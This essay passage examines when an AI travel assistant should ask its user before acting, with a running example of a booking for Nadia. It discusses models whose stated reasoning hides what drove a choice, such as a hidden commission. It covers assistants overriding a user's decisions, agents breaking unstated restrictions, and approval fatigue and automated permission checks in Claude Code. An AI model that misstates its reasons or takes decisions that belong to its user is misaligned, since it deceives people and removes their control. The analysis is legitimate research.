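The assistant becomes answerable for its reason only if the reason it gives is the one that produced the booking. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* warns that such text can persuade people without being faithful. It gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car whose vision system misclassifies a cyclist as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead, so the engineers look for the wrong fault. Similarly,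 if the assistant chose the hotel stay because of a commission but told Nadia it was for her sleep, she might delete her sleep records and keep getting hotels.

A common test of faithfulness plants a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the testers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. It also cites Young (2026), who tested 12 open-weight models and found faithfulness between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent, with training method a better predictor than model size. In another study it cites, training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

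The two sets of figures come from studies that covered different models and may have measured different things, so the gap between them does not show that models improved within a year. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness also varies with the task, and a model can appear faithful while leaving out a key factor. No single percentage therefore applies to travel bookings.

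Nadia's notice is also further removed from the decision than a chain of thought, because it is a separate text that the assistant writes for her after choosing. These studies did not measure how faithful such notices are. Under the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI did not show users the chain of thought, except possibly as a summary, partly for competitive reasons and partly because it may contain content that breaks OpenAI's rules.

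The percentage matters because it affects how far Nadia can trust a notice that doesn't mention a commission. Suppose a commission decides 30 of every 100 hotel bookings, and the assistant admits this in 20 per cent of those cases. Nadia would see 6 notices that mention a commission and 94 that don't. Of those 94, 24 would leave out the real reason, so about one in four would be misleading. If the assistant admitted it 90 per cent of the time, only 3 of the 73 notices that don't mention a commission would be misleading, or about 4 per cent.

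Developers can check a stated reason more directly. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes changing the factor the model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. If a developer altered Nadia's sleep records and the assistant still booked the train, the reason given in the notice would be doubtful.

The test can give the wrong result. If the assistant would prefer the train only when both the bad sleep and the commission were present, changing the sleep records would switch the booking to the flight. The stated reason would pass, even though the notice had left out the commission. If either factor was enough by itself, the booking would not change, and the stated reason would fail despite being true but incomplete. Testers would have to vary the commission as well, so they would first have to suspect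 that it had influenced the choice.

Nadia can't run such tests herself, but she can check other parts of the notice. The train is on her ticket, the price is on her statement, and the airline's site shows whether her usual flight still has seats. If the notice names the rejected flight and its fare, she has information she can rely on even if the stated reason for the choice is wrong. She should treat that reason as the assistant's claim about itself. An assistant that can't support the claim would do better to leave it out than to invent a caring reason.

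### Which notice answers which complaint

If Nadia objects that the assistant hid the train from her, the candid notice answers her objection, whether it comes before or after the booking, as long as the reason it gives is true. If she objects that she had no chance to stop the booking, a less detailed itinerary notice would be enough, but only if it reaches her well before payment and she reads it. If she objects that the assistant keeps booking trains, a notice about one ticket won't help much, and she needs to see the rule the assistant is following and be able to change it.

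No notice sent after the booking answers Nadia's complaint that the journey was hers to choose. The notice with a deadline doesn't answer it either, because it gives her only a veto. But a small change to that message would: "I'll book your usual flight at six. There's also a train on Monday evening, which might suit you better, as you've slept badly before early flights." Nadia gets the same facts and the same two hours to reply, and she loses nothing by missing the message.

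The assistant needs to tell the user much less in the other versions of the Paris booking. In Version A, the itinerary notice is enough, since the assistant has booked what she would expect and she mainly needs the details. In Version C, she can find her seat row on the ticket.

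## When should the assistant ask first, and do current assistants do so?

Nadia's assistant could leave the decision to her by asking: "Would you like your usual flight on Tuesday, or a train on Monday evening? You've slept badly before early flights." The assistant books nothing until she answers, so she has consented to whichever option it books, and it doesn't have to work out how far her original request extended or what her silence means.

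### Do what I mean and check

The AI alignment researcher Seth Herd would make checking part of a system's basic goal. His essay *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposes that the first artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) should "do what I mean and check". The system would learn what people tend to mean by their instructions, follow the instructions in that sense, and check with the person in charge before doing anything consequential. Herd does not want its goal to be helpfulness, because it would then have to interpret for itself what counts as helpful, as the assistant does in Version B.

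Herd models the assistant on a good employee. When her boss first asks for a set of reports, she confirms which ones she will prepare, where she will get the information and when she will finish. If he tells her to create a European division, she consults him before making any commitments, even if she is sure her plan would work, because each possible plan has different side effects. And even if she is quite certain that he wants a holiday deep down, she asks him before arranging cover for his work.

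She checks the reports because she may have misunderstood her boss. She already knows he wants a holiday, so she must have a different reason for asking about it. According to Herd, she asks because he would probably dislike her making the decision for him.

The form of the question matters too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, distinguishes agents that treat the user as a consultant from agents that treat her as an approver. The first kind may ask what she needs from a report before writing it. The second kind picks a format and asks her to confirm it, offering others only if she refuses. "Shall I book the Monday train?" treats Nadia as an approver. It is quicker to answer than an open question, and better than Version B because the assistant books nothing if she doesn't reply. But if she is busy, she may say yes without thinking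 about the flight.

### What asking costs

If an assistant asked Nadia about ten minor choices a day and she spent 20 seconds on each, she would spend about 20 hours a year answering, plus the time it took to get back to what she was doing. If she is in a meeting, a cheap fare may expire before she answers. More questions also don't always improve the result. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of coding agents that question a simulated user before they start work, warns that irrelevant or unusable answers can cancel out whatever an agent gains from asking more.

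People may also stop reading the questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence of carelessness. Partway through each session, a research company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers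 were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. The difference suggests that people use the chance to object when they are asked less often and about the direction of the work, though plans may also contain more to disagree with.

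Anthropic's solution is to have its assistants ask less often. In August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In this mode, an automatic check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the testers' experiment. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the check still missed 11 per cent, but he agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe.

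The check mainly flags dangerous actions, such as destructive or irreversible ones. It is not designed to identify which choices a user would want to make herself. A similar check on a travel assistant could stop it from emptying Nadia's bank account but still let it book her a refundable train on a Monday evening.

Users may also stop checking an assistant's choices because it is so often right. Alongside his hierarchy on Arbital, Yudkowsky warns of a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which a system is almost always right but occasionally very wrong, and its user is no longer alert enough to notice. People might be tempted to skip the check when the system is right 99 per cent of the time, although skipping it would be safe only at 99.999999 per cent. An assistant that makes 3,650 choices a year would make about 36 mistakes a year at the lower rate and one in about 27,000 years at the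 higher. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI powerful enough for one mistake to be a disaster, whereas most people could tolerate 36 poor restaurant choices a year.

Complacency can also cancel out most of the benefit of improving an ordinary assistant. Suppose an assistant proposes the wrong thing 10 per cent of the time and a wary user catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, so two choices in every 100 go wrong. Its developer then cuts the error rate to 2 per cent, and the user relaxes and catches only 10 per cent of the mistakes. Now 1.8 choices in every 100 go wrong, so she is hardly better off even though the assistant makes a fifth as many mistakes.

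### When is a question worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that the user doesn't want the choice the assistant would make, and L her loss if an unwanted choice stands. Let u be the cost of undoing it, and r its effective reversibility, the chance that an unwanted choice is in fact undone. If the assistant acts without asking, she loses nothing when she wants the choice. When she doesn't, she loses u if she undoes it and L if she doesn't. Her average loss is therefore p[(1 − r)L + ru]. If the assistant asks and she answers carefully, she loses only the time and trouble of answering. So the assistant should ask when

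cost of asking < p[(1 − r)L + ru]

In the earlier example, the assistant thought there was an 80 per cent chance that Nadia would pick the flight, so p is 0.2 for the flight and 0.8 for the train. Suppose that for both journeys r is 0.27, an unwanted booking that stands costs her £100, and undoing one costs £10. The part in square brackets is 0.73 × 100 + 0.27 × 10, or £75.70. The table also includes a train that is much easier to cancel, and a seat row. All the figures are invented.

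| Choice | p | r | L | u | Ask if asking costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early flight | 0.2 | 0.27 | £100 | £10 | about £15 |
| Monday train | 0.8 | 0.27 | £100 | £10 | about £61 |
| Monday train with a prompt message and one-tap cancellation | 0.8 | 0.77 | £100 | £1 | about £19 |
| Seat row | 0.3 | 0.05 | £1 | 50p | about 29p |

If reading and answering a message takes attention worth about £1 to Nadia, the assistant should ask about either journey but not about the seat. It could stop asking about the flight if it knew her well enough to be 99 per cent sure that she wanted it, because the threshold would then fall to about 76p.

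The assistant should compare the cost of asking with the average loss from the best choice it could make by itself. The high threshold for the train can be misleading because the train is not always that choice. Suppose Nadia is about to give a speech, and interrupting her would cost £30. That is below the train's £61 threshold, but the assistant should still book the flight without asking, because the average loss from doing so is only £15.

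The rule also depends on Nadia reading the question. If she notices an unwanted proposal only some of the time, the benefit of asking shrinks in proportion. If she noticed as rarely as the testers did, 13.6 per cent of the time, asking "Shall I book the Monday train?" would be worth only about £8, even though she probably doesn't want the train. She would presumably pay more attention to her own Monday evening than the testers paid to their commands. The assistant can also help by asking "Flight or train?", which she can't answer with an automatic yes.

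Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system that follows a similar rule. It uses a language model to generate several things the user might mean and how she would reply to a question. It then compares the expected result of asking, minus a penalty for the question and answer, with the expected result of acting now and perhaps receiving a correction. On a test of household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the simulated user's preferences. A model that the researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Always asking did about 6 points worse than the new system. In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct an answer, the system often calculated that asking first had no benefit, which also follows from the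 rule above when r is high and u is low.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule includes only harm. If cancelling were certain and free, r would be 1 and u would be 0, so the threshold would be zero for every booking, even one that Nadia would almost certainly refuse. An assistant following the rule could book the train every week and leave her to cancel it, which would give her a veto but not the choice itself, as the discussion of reversibility showed.

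The threshold is also zero when the assistant is certain that she wants what it would choose. If a neighbour borrows your car, correctly certain that you would have agreed, you lose nothing by the rule's measure, but you can still tell him that he should have asked. Herd's employee asks about the holiday in a similar situation.

Your annoyance could count as part of the harm, as Herd seems to suggest when he mentions the boss's dislike. But people who are used to others managing their lives may feel little annoyance. If annoyance were the only reason to ask, an assistant would have the least reason to ask the people whose decisions others most often make.

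The rule protects Nadia from Version B only if L reflects how much she would mind. If the assistant instead measures L by its own view of what is good for her, it may expect the train to benefit her, which makes the average loss negative. It would then never ask about the train, for the same reason that it chose it.

A defender of the rule could count a fixed amount, w, against deciding something that belongs to the user. If w were £5 for a journey and zero for a seat row, the assistant would ask about Nadia's flight whenever asking cost less than £5, even if it was sure of the answer. But it is hard to say what w should be, and anyone who thinks the decision is Nadia's by right will not accept that the assistant may make it for her whenever asking would cost £6. They would want the assistant to ask about some choices whatever the cost, except perhaps when it can't reach her in time.

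### Asking once for many choices

Nadia can avoid answering the same question every week by giving the assistant a standing preference, such as "Book the early flight unless I tell you otherwise." This suits matters where she nearly always wants the same thing. Where her answer varies but she cares about giving it, she can instead tell the assistant to ask her before certain kinds of decision, such as any booking that takes up an evening.

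Standing preferences can become too broad. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let through almost anything. By another measure, 62 per cent had either turned off the prompts entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. These users consented in advance, but some probably just wanted to stop an interruption. If Nadia replied "Just book whatever you think" to the assistant's ninth question of the morning, the assistant shouldn't take that as permission for Version B.

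Approval by category is less likely to weaken with repeated use, but someone has to define the categories. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of a user who asks for approval whenever an agent reaches a login screen, which is easy to recognise, but notes that an agent may find it hard to tell which of its actions are consequential. For Nadia, "travel" would be too broad because it includes the choice of seat row, and "anything over £200" would miss a cheap train that takes up her evening. A better list would name the things she wants to control, such as her evenings, her health information and messages sent in her name.

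*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2025) describes a doughnut-shaped model from research on proactive employees that offers a way to set limits on an assistant's initiative. At the center are an employee's fixed duties, where improvising is risky. In the surrounding zone, she may use her initiative because others can still correct her mistakes. Beyond the outer edge, she exceeds her role, even if she means well. For Nadia's assistant, getting her to Paris before the meeting is a fixed duty, choosing her seat row falls in the surrounding zone, and how she spends Monday evening is beyond the outer edge. The paper points out that the model limits where someone may take the initiative but does not cover whether she has understood the situation. Nadia's assistant could stay within those limits and still book her trip for the wrong Tuesday.

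As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Watching may work for programmers who have the agent's output in front of them. Nadia isn't watching her assistant compare trains, so she depends more on it to ask her.

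### What users want

Most people seem to want an assistant to ask them about some things but not everything. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) studied how 305 people responded to AI assistants with different levels of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted what the study calls soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action. "Soft" here seems to describe how far the assistant acts on its own, whereas for Feinberg it concerned whether the person's choice was voluntary. In *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), 272 people evaluated 23 everyday scenarios and chose partial delegation more often than any other option.

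Participants in the first study resisted fully autonomous action but did not always think it reduced their autonomy. They may have disliked it for other reasons, such as the risk of mistakes, or wanted to keep a decision without thinking of this as a matter of autonomy. A designer who only asked users whether they felt less autonomous could therefore miss much of their resistance.

The second study was exploratory, and both concerned ordinary situations, so they may be a poor guide to choices about medical treatment or housing. People may also behave differently when they have to answer the questions themselves. The many users who switched off Claude Code's prompts chose something closer to full delegation, though running commands on a programmer's computer is quite different from planning someone's evening.

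Asking doesn't always make help more welcome. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked full-time US workers to imagine preparing a client presentation. In the first experiment, 761 people imagined getting help from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, which they had either requested or not. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". With ChatGPT, the average threat rating was 2.37 for requested help and 2.70 for unrequested help. With Taylor, the difference was larger, at 1.83 and 2.83.

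The second experiment, with 571 people, tested two kinds of unrequested help from an AI presentation tool. The tool either offered to generate ideas and asked whether to proceed, or had already produced a draft. The average threat rating was 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft, compared with 2.47 for requested help. The small difference between the offer and the draft could easily be due to chance, so offering first did not clearly make the help less threatening. In both experiments, people who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help.

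This result counts against the idea that a confirmation step removes the insult in paternalism. An offer of help can imply just as clearly as a finished draft that someone isn't coping. But the experiments measured how people felt about an imagined event and what they expected to do afterwards, not whether the help wronged them or whether they went on to use such tools. Also, Nadia asked for help and left only the method open. A question such as "Flight or train?" arises naturally from doing what she requested, so it is less likely to suggest that she can't manage. A question such as "Shall I book the train, since you don't cope well with early starts?" would suggest that.

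### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on six ways of supporting a user's control over her life, including asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to her. For each of the six, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and scored their quality. The researchers then picked 500 varied messages from the best 2,000. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked each answer out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. The final score is the percentage of available points, so 50 per cent does not mean that a model asked a question half the time.

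On messages that left out crucial information, the 20 models scored an average of only 12.8 per cent for asking clarifying questions, and twelve scored under 10 per cent. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9 per cent, while GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored about a third. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped after almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit.

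Models averaged 38.7 per cent on leaving important decisions to the user. Anthropic's models averaged 60.7 per cent, Meta's 30.3, xAI's 21.4 and OpenAI's 21.2. OpenAI's models ranged from 48.8 per cent for o3 to 3.5 for GPT-4.1 and 2.1 for GPT-4.1-Mini. A typical answer expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared o3's marks for 900 answers with ratings from 468 people. The marks agreed with people's average rating better than one person's rating agreed with the average of the others. But whether a high score is good depends on the user. The researchers accept that an experienced user may prefer a good guess to a question. In the tests of important decisions, the user asked the model to decide and gave reasons, such as stress. The researchers think a model shouldn't decide because it knows so little about the user's situation. That worry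 is sensible, but refusing an adult's explicit request so that she keeps control of her life is itself somewhat paternalistic.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The scores describe how assistants behaved then, and they can't show how often newer ones ask.

### Tests of newer models

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on incomplete instructions for 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran every version three times with each of five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

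When the goal was unclear, the share of runs in which the agent completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the restrictions were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the intended restrictions fell by 73. Some of that 73-point drop was unavoidable, because no agent can reliably follow a rule nobody has mentioned. But real users also leave out restrictions, and the agents mostly completed the task anyway.

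The agents received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of full answers from how the same agents did on the complete instructions. Answers would have helped the agents finish some of the incomplete work, but most of the restrictions they broke would still have been broken. The agents seem to have often failed to ask when a missing restriction mattered. A missing restriction usually doesn't halt the work the way a missing goal can, so nothing may prompt the agent to ask about it. Nadia's request is missing a restriction, and the assistant can easily book the Monday train without learning that she wants to be at home that evening.

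Other tests also suggest that models ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one study in which ten language models asked too few questions, and even fewer as conversations got longer, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed pieces according to a partner's instructions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification too rarely for the researchers to tell whether they asked about the right things. *LHAW* (2026) gives agents a tool for asking the user questions during long tasks, and measures how often they use it and how much each question helps. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models differed widely in how they used the tool.

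Claude Code does stop to ask in everyday use. Anthropic had Claude classify why it had stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns from late 2025 and early 2026. The most common reason, at 35 per cent of stops, was to let the user choose between possible approaches, which is a question about means the user left open. Another 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11 per cent were to get approval before acting. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic notes that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments. The percentages cover only the times it stopped, so they don't measure how often it should have asked and didn't.

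Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased. A model that reasons for longer may find an interpretation that seems good enough, when the user could have clarified the request in one line.

Telling a model to ask more doesn't reliably help either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such instructions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained models with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and the other on whether the model asks when a query is ambiguous and answers when it isn't. This training could help an assistant that doesn't know whether Nadia wants the flight or the train. It might not prevent Version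 B, in which the assistant already expects her to choose the flight and so may see nothing to clarify.
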